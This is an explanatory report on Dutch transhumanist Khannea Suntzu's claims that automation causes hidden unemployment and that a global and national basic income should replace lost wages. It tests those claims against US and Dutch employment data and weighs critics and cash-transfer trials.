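# Khannea Suntzu on automation, technological unemployment and basic income

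## Who Khannea Suntzu is and what record survives of her essays

Khannea Suntzu is a transhumanist writer and artist who works in the Netherlands. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of human life. Suntzu shares the movement's usual interests in longevity, machine intelligence and space, but much of her political argument is about wages. She holds that automation is destroying paid work faster than official figures show, and that a basic income should replace the lost pay. She also sits on the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks (human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future).

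She describes a process usually called technological unemployment, in which people lose paid work because machines or software do it more cheaply or better, and not enough new work replaces it. By this definition, a factory that swaps its welders for robots adds to technological unemployment only if there is too little other work for people like the welders.

A basic income is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test and no duty to work. Mureithi (2026) describes it in nearly the same way in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, a news article for the Basic Income Earth Network, and says its purpose is to provide a basic level of economic security. Unlike an unemployment benefit, which normally stops when the recipient finds a job, a basic income continues.

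Her complaint about official figures also depends on which figure she means. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people in work or looking for it) that has no job. The employment rate is the share of a whole age group that has a job. In an imaginary town of 100 adults, where 60 have jobs and 5 are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 5 out of 65, or 7.7%, and the employment rate is 60%. If three workers lose their jobs and don't look for new ones, and two of the original job-seekers give up, 57 people are in work and 3 are looking. The employment rate falls to 57%, but the unemployment rate also falls, to 5%, without anyone manipulating the figures.

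### Her public work from 2010 onwards

The earliest firmly dated trace of her work comes from TransVision 2010. *TransVision 2010, October 22-24 in Milan* (Prisco, 2010) announced the event as a global transhumanist conference and community convention. The Italian Transhumanist Association led it, and Humanity+, which had organized most earlier TransVision meetings, allowed the use of the name but had no other part in it. Giulio Prisco, who helped run the event, counted about 65 participants in Milan over the three days and about 30 more online.

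Prisco (2010) mentions Suntzu once in his report after the conference, *TransVision 2010, October 22-24, 2010*. She presented a model of a Bernal sphere (a design for a spherical space settlement) that Simon Deering had built for Martine Rothblatt's Terasem Movement. Her Lifeboat Foundation profile adds that she spoke at the conference about energy and named power systems in space as the ideal, if nearly unaffordable, answer to the depletion of oil. The two accounts are broadly compatible, but neither connects her appearance in Milan with jobs. The organisers filmed the event and Prisco later announced almost complete video coverage, so a recording of her contribution may still exist, and it would be better evidence than a summary.

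The next records of her are from 2013 and 2014. Lifeboat Foundation's *Human Destiny is to Eliminate Death* (2013), a notice for an anthology of that name, lists her and Rothblatt among the contributors. The book is about immortalism, the view that people should aim to live indefinitely. A short author note from Lifeboat Foundation describes her as a transhumanist and "virtual activist". An IEET page, apparently for an online panel on virtual reality in May 2014, introduces her as an artist in Second Life, an online world built mostly by its users. The same page lists Prisco as a director of the institute, so she had at least one personal link to its leadership.

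These dated items come from the years when she probably wrote her essays on work, and they show her occupied with space, immortality and virtual worlds. The only surviving texts that contain her argument about jobs are undated.

She still writes on her blog, where she spells her name Khannea Sun'Tzu. *Advanced Gamers Discussing Pro Character Transfers in the Year 2042* (Sun'Tzu, 2026), posted there on 29 November 2026, imagines a conversation between a newcomer who wants to bring her characters into a fictional universe and the man who runs it. Much of the blog's recent material is of this kind, so it is a risky source of forecasts. *Discover Azzah* (Sun'Tzu, 2025), a property brochure from an imaginary 2035, appears below a notice that the site is speculative fiction and strategic foresight, "not advocacy, instruction, or prediction". A date in one of these stories is therefore not evidence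 of when she expects something to happen. The notice does not apply to essays she published elsewhere a decade earlier.

### The IEET and its reasons for thinking this time is different

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) is a think tank that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded in the United States in 2004. Its position is technoprogressivism, the view that technology can increase freedom and welfare if it is safe and everyone shares fairly in its benefits. Both conditions appear in the short statement of purpose on the IEET website. IEET's longer statement, *Technoprogressive Ideology*, adds that regulation should be democratic and transparent, and applies the idea to subjects including control over one's own body, life extension and patents.

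In that longer statement, the institute says it believes that "this time is different" and that this century's technologies will sharply reduce the demand for human labour of all kinds. It wants political and economic reform early enough for technological unemployment to benefit everyone and not only an elite.

Most economists would first object that people have feared technological unemployment before and been wrong. Cyril Gazengel, a software engineer on the staff of the French Transhumanist Association, addressed this objection in *The Labor Transition* (2014), an essay on the institute's site. In Gazengel's account, machines and better methods moved workers from farms to factories. Automation and cheaper foreign labour then cut factory jobs in the West, and workers moved into services. Each time, the new sector grew fast enough to absorb both the displaced workers and a rising population.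 Gazengel argues that machines have now started to take over service work too, with expert systems that can stand in for doctors in diagnosis and for traders in finance. The essay also describes "lights-out" factories that run for 30 days without anyone present, though engineers still come in each month for maintenance.

Hughes made the more economic version of the case in the institute's journal. *A Strategic Opening for a Basic Income Guarantee in the Global Crisis* starts from an employer's choice between spending on machines and spending on wages. As robots and expert systems become cheaper and more capable, machines become the more profitable option in a growing number of jobs, at every skill level and in both poor and rich countries. A smaller share of the population can then find work. Hughes expected desktop manufacturing and biomedicine to worsen the problem at a time when governments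 were already trying to cut social spending.

A standard objection is that automation makes goods cheaper, so people buy more of them and the extra demand creates jobs. Hughes answers with the example of the computer industry, where prices fell and demand rose sharply, but American employment in making computers and electronics dropped by half over two decades. Hughes says the higher profits went into more machinery, speculation and the fortunes of the richest one percent.

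The example is good evidence against the claim that cheaper products always bring more jobs in the industry that makes them, but it doesn't establish the wider conclusion that this time is different. Hughes grants that jobs in programming and technical support rose over the same period. Some of the lost factory jobs may also have gone abroad rather than to robots, since Gazengel's own history describes manufacturing moving to countries with lower wages. The wider conclusion would need evidence that displaced workers across the whole economy had no other jobs to move into, which a single industry cannot provide.

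The institute has kept to its view. IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, which looks back over twenty years, presents a universal basic income as its solution to "the technological unemployment that we expect to face". The IEET still places mass technological unemployment in the future, whereas Suntzu dates a hidden rise in unemployment from the late 1990s. Her remedy is close to the institute's, but her diagnosis is much more drastic.

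### The missing essays

None of Suntzu's essays for the IEET could be read for this report. Searches of the institute's site, reposts, replies on other people's blogs and her own blog have so far turned up no essay by her on work, automation or income, and no title, publication date, thesis or reader comment for one.

The essays may still be online. The IEET has rebuilt its website, and some old addresses no longer lead anywhere useful. The one for IEET's *20080414 Millennialism* (2008) brings up only the site's menu, though that menu has an entry for a "legacy website". Other essays from the period are still online. Gazengel's is at an address made up of the author's surname and the date, 14 March 2014, and the page still has the full text, the author's biography and an exchange with a reader. A similarly preserved essay by Suntzu would supply nearly everything now missing, including the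 replies she received, but finding it by its address requires knowing the exact day it was published.

Writers in her circle published in several outlets, including *H+ Magazine*, Transhumanity.net and Immortal Life, the group behind the 2013 anthology, so those outlets are worth searching. The page "My Political Positions", listed in her blog's menu, is also worth looking for. It would not open, but it is probably the most direct statement of her views now online.

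### Two versions of one profile

The surviving record consists of two short profiles of her on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, both titled *Khannea Suntzu* and both available in full. Apart from the title, they have almost nothing in common. The profile on the site's Russian mirror mentions TransVision 2010, while the one on the Spanish mirror describes her as a ChatGPT specialist. Both are in English.

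| | Lifeboat Foundation, citing TransVision 2010 | Lifeboat Foundation, mentioning ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First concern | Energy depletion, especially peak oil | Capitalism, as an existential risk |
| Second concern | Hidden unemployment, up 1 to 2% a year since the late 1990s | Inequality and unemployment from automation, with no figure |
| Feared outcome | Collapse on the Soviet pattern, made worse by elites holding on to their wealth | Irreversible fractures in society |
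| Source of hope | The right values in place before a Singularity | Longer lives, and with them longer-term thinking |
| Basic income | A global one, with a national one on top | Global and national |

Peak oil is the point when world oil production reaches its maximum and starts to decline. The Singularity is a supposed point when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict.

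Neither profile is dated, so their order has to come from their contents. One mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so it can't be older than that. The other must be later than October 2010. It is almost certainly the earlier text, perhaps by ten years or more, because it contains nothing more recent than the Milan conference, and peak oil was a much more common worry around 2010 than it is today.

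If so, the constant part of her position is fairly small: a basic income at two levels, the claim that official statistics hide the true extent of unemployment, and a belief that economic breakdown could threaten humanity as a whole. The later text leaves out oil, space power and the Singularity, and adds capitalism and life extension. In the Lifeboat Foundation text that cites TransVision, unemployment rises year after year, but only the later text names automation as the cause.

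Profiles are weaker evidence than essays, and these two are weak even for profiles because they give conclusions without the reasoning behind them and cite no data. Both refer to Suntzu in the third person and are unsigned, so it is unclear whether she wrote them, approved them or only supplied the facts. They were also written years apart, so they are a poor record of what she thought in between, when the IEET essays were probably written.

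The later Lifeboat Foundation text says she has argued "for over a decade" that capitalism is an existential risk, which would date the argument to roughly the years of those essays. The earlier profile contains a similar idea, that elites grow more ruthless about keeping what they regard as theirs while society breaks down, but it does not mention capitalism and puts an oil shortage first among the dangers. She may have been making the broader argument by then in places that are now hard to find, or she may have come to it later and dated it back, and a single dated essay could settle which.

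## How she argues that machines are making human labour obsolete

Suntzu's argument about jobs takes up only a few sentences in her two profiles and leaves out most of the steps. She doesn't identify the machines or the jobs, or explain why new kinds of work won't replace the old ones. Hughes and Gazengel tried to fill those gaps, and she may well agree with them, but the profiles don't show whether she does. Nor does she claim in the profiles that human labour is becoming obsolete, since unemployment can be high and rising while most people still have jobs.

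Neither profile contains a dated forecast. According to the earlier Lifeboat Foundation text, she claims that unemployment has risen "1 to 2 %" each year since the late 1990s, in real terms and "not doctored government statistics". This is the only claim about jobs in either profile that is precise enough to test. The earlier text doesn't give automation as the cause of the rise, so the test is whether work has been disappearing at that rate for any reason.

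### What "1 to 2 %" a year would mean

The phrase could mean percentage points, which would take an unemployment rate of 5% to 6% or 7% after a year, or relative growth, which would take it to 5.05% or 5.1%. The gap between the two readings is small at first but very large after twenty years. The table starts both from a rate of 5% in 1998, an illustrative figure that she does not give.

| Reading | Unemployment in 2012 | Unemployment in 2025 |
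|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 to 2 percentage points a year | 19–33% | 32–59% |
| Grows by 1 to 2% of itself a year | 5.7–6.6% | 6.5–8.5% |

She almost certainly means percentage points. If she meant relative growth of 1 or 2% a year, her "real" unemployment rate for 2012 would be lower than the official American rate of about 8%, and the government would have been exaggerating the problem. A higher starting rate would weaken this objection, but such slow growth would still be an odd basis for a warning about social collapse.

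The percentage-point reading is dramatic enough to fit the warning. Its upper end for 2012 is well above the roughly 25% that American unemployment reached in the Great Depression. If unemployment kept rising by 2 points a year, nobody in the labour force would have a job by about 2045; at 1 point a year, that would take until the 2090s. She doesn't extend the trend herself, but the trend is the closest thing in the profiles to a timetable for the end of human labour.

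### How unemployment can be hidden

Her suspicion of the official unemployment rate has a reasonable basis, since the rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work. That includes Suntzu herself, whom the earlier Lifeboat Foundation profile describes as "not employed, and not looking", and formally retired. Leaving her out seems right, because she presents her retirement as a choice. It would be much harder to justify leaving out a 55-year-old welder who retired because no one was hiring welders. A count of "real" unemployment has to distinguish between these two cases, and Suntzu gives no method for doing so.

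For years, Dutch employers used the national disability insurance scheme as a fairly painless way to shed workers, many of whom could still have done some kind of job. Around 2002, nearly a million people were on disability benefits in a country of about 16 million. Economists treated some of them as hidden unemployed, and someone living in the Netherlands in the late 1990s had good reason to distrust the official unemployment rate. But the government then tightened the rules and the number of recipients fell, so this source of hidden unemployment can't explain a rise that continues every year.

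The earlier profile also calls government statistics "doctored", which implies that officials falsify the numbers. The later Lifeboat Foundation profile calls them "misleading", which requires only that the definition leaves out people who matter. The second charge is much easier to defend, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics partly concedes it by publishing a broader measure alongside the usual one, adding people who want a job but have stopped looking and part-timers who want full-time work. The broader measure rose from 8% in 1998 to nearly 15% in 2012, or about half a point a year. That is a serious deterioration, though only half her lower figure. By 2024 the measure was back below 8%.

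### A test that doesn't depend on who counts as unemployed

She could reasonably reply that the broader measure still relies on officials to decide who wants work. The employment rate avoids this problem because it only requires counting the people who have jobs. The most useful version covers ages 25 to 54, when most people have finished their education and few have retired, so longer studies and an ageing population have little effect on it.

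In 1998, about 84% of Americans in this age group were in the labour force and about 81% had a job. Suppose everyone who lost work after that stayed in the "real" labour force, whether or not the government still counted them. If real unemployment had started at 5% and followed her path in percentage points, between 56% and 68% of the age group would have had jobs in 2012, and between 34% and 57% in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the actual figures at about 76% in 2012 and 80–81% in 2025.

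So the claim is wrong by a wide margin in the United States, and the error grows with time. For 2025, the official survey counts roughly 30 to 60 million more people as working than her figures imply. A change of definition can't explain a gap that large. The government would have to be inventing the jobs, and employers' payrolls and tax receipts would have to match the invented numbers.

The Dutch figures fit her argument even less well. Around 80% of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs at the turn of the century, and the share was higher in the early 2020s, largely because more women had taken paid work.

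The American figures do support a weaker version of her complaint. Between 1998 and 2012 the employment rate for this age group fell by more than 5 percentage points, and about half of that fall came from people who had left the labour force, whom the unemployment rate excludes. If she was writing in the early 2010s, she was right that the unemployment rate understated the loss of work in America, but she was badly wrong about the size of the loss, which later reversed.

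### What the employment rate can miss

People usually count as employed if they did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week. If machines took half of everyone's hours but nobody lost a job completely, the employment rate would not change. This matters especially in the Netherlands, where part-time work is more common than almost anywhere else in the rich world. Many Dutch part-timers prefer shorter hours, so part-time work isn't itself a sign of displacement, but the employment rate there can rise even if the average person works fairly few hours. The employment rate also doesn't measure pay, so a machinist who loses a skilled job and finds a worse one in a warehouse still counts as employed.

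An average can also hide opposite movements. American women aged 25 to 54 are slightly more likely to have a job now than in the late 1990s, while men of the same age are a few percentage points less likely. The age range leaves out anyone who fails to find a first job at 22 or loses a last one at 58, so displacement that began among the youngest or oldest workers would not show up at first.

The former Soviet Union, which the earlier Lifeboat Foundation profile mentions as a source of lessons, shows how much job counts can leave out. Russian output fell by roughly 40% in the 1990s, but employment fell much less. Firms kept people on the books but cut their hours, sent them on unpaid leave or paid them months late. A test based on employment would not have captured most of that hardship.

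The Soviet case, though, does not fit her argument that growing unemployment causes collapse. In Russia the political and economic system broke down before the work disappeared, and machines had very little to do with either.

### Machines, politics or demand

Even a correct figure for lost work would not show that machines caused the loss. By the middle of the decade many people assumed that machines had caused it or soon would. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), the blog of legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher, has the text of a public talk that opens with a pile of books on the subject by Federico Pistono, Martin Ford and others, all from the previous five years. If Suntzu's earlier profile dates from around 2010, she was warning about disappearing work before most of these books came out. The critics below were answering this wider literature, and none of them mentions her in the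 passages discussed here.

Dale Carrico (2015), a rhetorician and persistent critic of transhumanism, offered a political explanation. He blamed deregulation, regressive taxes and attacks on organised labour, and complained that futurists repackage the results as technology stealing jobs. The comparison between America and the Netherlands gives this some support. Employers in both countries could buy similar machines, but over the years when she says work was disappearing, employment between the ages of 25 and 54 fell in America and rose in the Netherlands. The comparison is imperfect because Dutch women started from a lower level of paid work and had more room to catch up. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that technology alone sets the number of jobs.

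Carrico's objection is less damaging to her later position, where she blames the pursuit of profit as well as automation. She could say that machines make it possible to do without workers and that capitalism determines what happens to the workers. But then the harm would depend on institutions, and she would need to explain why a change in labour law or taxation couldn't prevent much of it.

A third explanation is weak demand. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, recalls a national commission that studied automation for the US government in the 1960s, when productivity was rising so fast that some people feared it would outstrip the demand for labour. The commission concluded that technological change helps determine which places, industries and people unemployment affects, but that the general level of demand for goods and services matters far more to total unemployment.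 American employment after 1998 seems to fit this explanation better than steady displacement. It dropped steeply after the financial crisis of 2008, then recovered over the following decade as spending recovered, even though employers kept their robots and software.

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, also gave what is probably the best general answer to the displacement argument in those years. Most jobs consist of several tasks. When a machine takes over some, the remaining tasks often become more valuable, because the worker can get more done and the product becomes cheaper. Whether employment falls depends on how much more of the product people then buy and how much of the work still needs a person.

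His best-known example is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, to about 400,000, yet the number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling loans and other services.

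This is a good reply to anyone who infers lost jobs directly from the spread of machines, and Lifeboat Foundation records no answer to it from Suntzu. But Autor's mechanism only works while customers still want the part of the job that the machine can't do. Hughes's argument that machines will become cheaper than people across nearly all kinds of work implies that this part will shrink. The later fall in teller jobs gives Hughes some support. Once customers could bank online, they needed branches less, banks closed thousands of them, and the number of tellers fell well below its 1980 level.

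## Why she wants a basic income and what has been said against it

If machines become cheaper than people at most kinds of work, anyone who lives on wages will need another income. Suntzu proposes a global basic income for everyone in the world, with each country paying a national one on top. The earlier Lifeboat Foundation profile lists the global payment among the fundamental human rights she wants to extend, so her case for it doesn't rest entirely on her unemployment figures, which were far off.

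She doesn't say how much either layer would pay, where the money would come from, which institution would collect and distribute it, or whether pensions and other benefits would continue. Guy Standing, an economist who has long campaigned for basic income, is more specific. In *The ethical and economic case for Basic Income*, Standing (2025) defines it as a modest payment to individuals, smaller for children, that the state can't withdraw. Suntzu would have to settle such details for both layers and decide what happens to migrants. A Ghanaian nurse in Rotterdam would presumably still get the global payment, but her national payment could come from Ghana, the Netherlands or both.

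### From lost wages to existential risk

The two profiles contain most of an argument for why this is urgent. Put in order, the argument is roughly that machines replace paid work and their owners keep the gains. As everyone else gets poorer, elites use their power to protect what they have. Society then breaks down, which endangers humanity as a whole.

The step about owners is mostly a reconstruction, since she complains of inequality and the pursuit of profit without saying where the lost wages go. A firm whose output is worth 100 might pay 60 in wages and leave 40 for the owners. If machines cut the wage bill to 10 and nothing else changes, the owners get 90. In practice the machines cost money, and competition would pass some of the gain to customers through lower prices, though these are not much help to a customer with no income.

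The Soviet comparison works best for her remark about elites growing more ruthless. Well-connected Russians profited greatly from the collapse. In 1995 the Russian government borrowed from a handful of banks and put up shares in state oil and metals companies as security. It didn't repay, and the bankers acquired the companies cheaply in auctions they largely controlled. Male life expectancy had already fallen from about 64 in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. This is good evidence that elites exploit a collapse, though it is weaker evidence for the claim that they cause it.

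The last step of Suntzu's argument, from a broken society to an existential risk, is the hardest to defend. Russia's collapse shortened many lives, but the country survived and its economy later recovered. It could have gone much worse, because the Soviet state left behind tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and an army that often went unpaid. To support her claim, Suntzu would need to identify a danger of this kind or explain why a collapse would be worldwide or permanent, and she does neither.

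Philosophers have defended a more cautious version. In *Inequality and the Long Term Future*, Schmidt and Juijn argue that inequality could make existential catastrophe more likely, though they call this part of their case somewhat speculative. They argue that even a small increase in the risk would be a reason to reduce inequality, because so much is at stake. Suntzu makes a much stronger claim in the later Lifeboat Foundation text, that capitalism has already "become an existential risk to humanity".

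Katja Grace (2026), who studies the future of AI, treats mass unemployment and human extinction as basically one issue in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, and expects them to arrive together in likely scenarios. But unemployment mainly threatens people who have no capital, while extinction would kill the owners too. In Suntzu's story the elites keep their wealth, so the outcome she fears is probably closer to permanent, drastic harm for most people than to extinction.

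### The Singularity "we deserve"

Her view of the Singularity fits that reading. According to the earlier Lifeboat Foundation text, she thinks the only way to stop it from killing "great slices of humanity" is to first give society the values people want to inherit afterwards. Presumably she means that a society that treats people without market value as a burden will build machines that do the same. She doesn't explain how society's values would get into the machines.

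The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and so earns the same rate of return. The distribution of wealth would then stay roughly as it was before the Singularity. If all capital grew a thousandfold, a person with $1 million would have $1 billion and a person with $1,000 would have $1 million, but a person with nothing would still have nothing. A basic income would matter most to that last person. Equal returns would preserve inequality even in a society with generous values, unless the society acted on those values and redistributed wealth.

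Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the Singularity, doubts that elites could keep the benefits to themselves. In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, an exchange of letters, he and Ting discuss the fear that only the rich will be enhanced. Kurzweil answers that the price of information technology regularly falls by about half, and that mobile phones went from a luxury to about six billion in use within 15 years. This is a fair reply about gadgets, but it is less reassuring about rent, since land doesn't get cheaper in the same way, and owning a phone doesn't give anyone a share in the company that made it.

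### What the payment would leave in place

With a basic income, people who lost their jobs would not lose all their income. Social breakdown would probably be less likely too, because people who can pay for food and housing have less reason to be desperate. Most of the rest of the chain of events she describes would still happen. Suppose the government taxes the owners of the imaginary firm 30 of their 90 and gives it to the former workers. The owners still have 60, still decide what the firm does, and can still pay for a campaign to abolish the tax.

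Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, suspects that transhumanists like basic income because they think most people's endeavours aren't worth much, so handing out money seems the humane option (*Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, 2025). She adds that whoever pays can stop paying if keeping everyone alive becomes too expensive. The first point seems unfair to Suntzu, who supports basic income alongside "radical personal self-empowerment". The second is a serious problem for her because, unlike workers, who can strike, people who live on a transfer have nothing to withhold, and a parliament can repeal a right to income.

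Fouksman and Klein (2019), in *Radical transformation or technological intervention?*, distinguish between a basic income that shifts economic power and one that serves as a technical fix. Suntzu's attacks on capitalism suggest she wants the shift in power, but a cash payment alone could easily be just a technical fix. Some people prefer predistribution, which spreads ownership before the income arises. *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*, an October 2025 panel discussion, considered it as an alternative to basic income.

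Hughes (2014) combined the two approaches in a plan he wrote for the IEET's journal. His basic income would replace disability and unemployment insurance, Social Security (the American state pension) and other parts of the welfare state. Progressive taxes, consumption taxes and public ownership of wealth would pay for it. He discusses, as one option, a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state investment fund that would buy company shares. The fund would give the public some of the owners' 90 directly and, if it voted its shares, some say over the firms.

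Hughes's plan is national, so it has no equivalent of Suntzu's global layer. She hopes longer lives will make people think further ahead, but he worries that they will leave more pensioners depending on fewer workers. The United States had five workers for each Social Security recipient in 1960 and three in 2012, and he expected two by 2030 even without any breakthrough against ageing.

### Can anyone afford it?

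Suntzu names no amount, so any costing is illustrative and not hers. A payment of $1 a day to 8 billion people would cost $2.92 trillion a year. That is about 2.4% of world output, which is now roughly $120 trillion, and slightly more than governments spent on their armed forces in 2024. The net cost would be lower, because someone who receives $365 and pays $365 more in tax is no better or worse off.

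The world could afford a dollar a day, but that would buy a resident of Amsterdam only about two coffees a week. In Malawi, where output per person is under $2 a day, it would transform people's lives. Paying $10 a day would take about 24% of world output and still fall far short of a living in the Netherlands. Her plan could therefore be cheap or enormously expensive, depending on the size of the payment, which she doesn't specify, and on how much the national layer adds.

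Hughes estimates that merging the main existing US benefits into one payment would provide only about $5,000 a year per adult. The average retired worker was then getting about $15,500 from Social Security, so replacing that pension with the new payment would have cut it by two-thirds. Raising the payment to the official poverty line for one person, then about $11,700, would have cost roughly another $1.6 trillion a year, or 9% of American output. Hughes accepts that a reasonable basic income would need steep tax rises.

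Automation could make those taxes harder to collect. Katarzyna Gajewska, another contributor to the issue, argued that technological unemployment would cripple governments by shrinking taxable incomes, and that a basic income would add to the burden. The size of the loss depends on what the government taxes. In the imaginary firm, a 30% tax on wages raises 18 before automation and 3 afterwards. A tax of about 17% on the owners' 90 would make up the difference, so long as they can't move the money abroad. Mark Walker, also writing in the issue, preferred a value-added tax, which people pay when they spend.

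Some technology executives answer that AI will make goods so plentiful that large transfers won't cause inflation. In an article listed by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026), Tuğba Özay and Ekkehard Ernst call this claim empirically weak and add that it wouldn't follow even if AI did destroy most jobs. Cheap software doesn't create more flats in Amsterdam, and if everyone has more money to spend on the same flats, much of it may go to landlords.

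### Would people lose their sense of purpose?

Gary Marchant, Yvonne Stevens and James Hennessy worried in the 2014 issue that a basic income would corrode the social fabric and leave people without "a meaningful purpose to their lives", a view Hughes (2014) quotes in *Are Technological Unemployment and a Basic Income Guarantee Inevitable or Desirable?*. Hughes replies that universal health care and the welfare state became sources of solidarity in most rich countries. This answers the worry about the social fabric better than the one about purpose.

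Suntzu, who keeps busy with art and argument, is a weak counterexample because she chose to stop working. Better evidence comes from the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, who found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement. Their days changed very little, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. Some of the misery of unemployment seems to come from failing to meet the social norm of having a job, which might weaken if few people worked.

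The alternative is to preserve jobs. Hughes thinks this gets harder as machines improve, because a rule such as New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol makes people pay more for something a machine could do. He likes shorter working weeks because he thinks they improve workers' lives, but cites research finding that France's 35-hour week reduced employment.

The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs asked in 2022 when it would be best to pay people not to work. They imagined a planner who wants the greatest total welfare and can divide work and income freely. In a simplified version of their reasoning, a person should work if the benefit of what they produce exceeds the unpleasantness of the job. Automation lowers that benefit by reducing the value of human labour and by making society richer, so that each extra unit of output matters less. The planner therefore phases out work gradually,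 starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, and lets anyone who enjoys working continue.

Korinek and Juelfs allow for cases where the planner should encourage work, for instance if jobs create friendships or political stability that workers don't take into account. They suspect that in the long run society would do better to provide these things in other ways. Their result supports Suntzu's remedy if machines produce a lot, human labour is worth little and someone can redistribute the proceeds, though her account of elites gives reason to doubt the last condition.

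### What a cash trial can test

Critics also worry that a basic income will lead people to quit their jobs while those jobs still exist. One of the largest American tests, backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, ran in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. The researchers, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month. White (2025), in *From innovation to inequality*, mistakenly says that all 3,000 received $1,000 a month.

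In the results they published in 2024, the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour force by 2 percentage points, and recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, or eight or nine working days a year. Their annual income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower, but with the payments they were still far better off overall. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. Recipients didn't stop working en masse, but the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs, contrary to hopes that the money would help them find better work.

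A trial in rural Kenya is closer to Suntzu's global layer. The charity GiveDirectly has been paying adults in some villages about $0.75 a day, and the payments are due to last 12 years. Early results showed no overall fall in work, though people moved from wage labour into their own small businesses.

Neither trial can show what would happen in an economy without jobs. The American recipients could choose whether to work, so the trial measured how many turned down work they could get, but in the future Suntzu describes there is no such work. The payments also went to too few people to change wages, rents or elections, and donors supplied the money, so nobody nearby had to pay a new tax. The payments lasted only three years, so a sensible person would keep a career going. Even if everyone in a trial thrived, we still wouldn't know whether a whole country could live this way for decades, with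 a small group of owners paying for it.

### Would voters and owners agree to it?

Marchant and his co-authors also thought a basic income was politically infeasible at a time of government cutbacks. Hughes pointed to an American poll in which 35% supported extending Social Security to everyone as a basic income and 54% opposed it. He hoped for a coalition between left-wingers who want economic security and conservatives who want a smaller welfare bureaucracy, but he expected it to splinter once the conservatives saw the taxes. Support for his funding ideas was lower, at 31% for a sovereign wealth fund and 25% for a land value tax.

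Hughes also had hopes for a referendum in Switzerland, but in 2016 about 77% of voters rejected the proposal. Like Suntzu's, it set no amount and no source of funding, so opponents could assume the worst.

He also replies more generally that support will grow as jobs disappear. That may be true of voters, but Suntzu's argument suggests that elites will become more opposed. If they defend their wealth more fiercely as society weakens, they will resist the tax hardest when people need it most, and workers whose labour is no longer needed will have lost the power to strike. This is a good reason to introduce a basic income early, while labour still has some bargaining power, and it fits her insistence on settling society's values before the Singularity.

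### Who would pay across borders?

Riccardo Campa, a sociologist who wrote two essays for the 2014 issue, argued that firms will try to escape redistribution by moving to countries that tax and regulate them less. He proposed state ownership of banks and industry, with a limited period of economic isolation. This might protect a national basic income, but it is hard to reconcile with a global one, which requires money to cross borders every month.

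Even a dollar a day would require large transfers between countries. If every country contributed 2.4% of its output, the Netherlands would pay in about $32 billion a year and its residents would get back less than $7 billion. The difference is roughly three times what the Dutch government spent in 2024 on foreign aid, which it has since been cutting. Malawians would receive a sum equal to more than half of their country's current annual output, nearly all of it from abroad.

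Governments can sometimes cooperate on tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which reduces the gain from shifting profits abroad. But in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules of the 2021 agreement, which also did not require rich countries to share the proceeds with poor ones.

For now, most cash sent across borders on basic-income principles comes from charities. Tamburini (2026), in *The Case for a Universal Basic Income in the Era of A.I*, says these principles guide the organisation Social Income's work in Sierra Leone. It relies on donations, so recipients have no legal claim to the money if donors stop giving.
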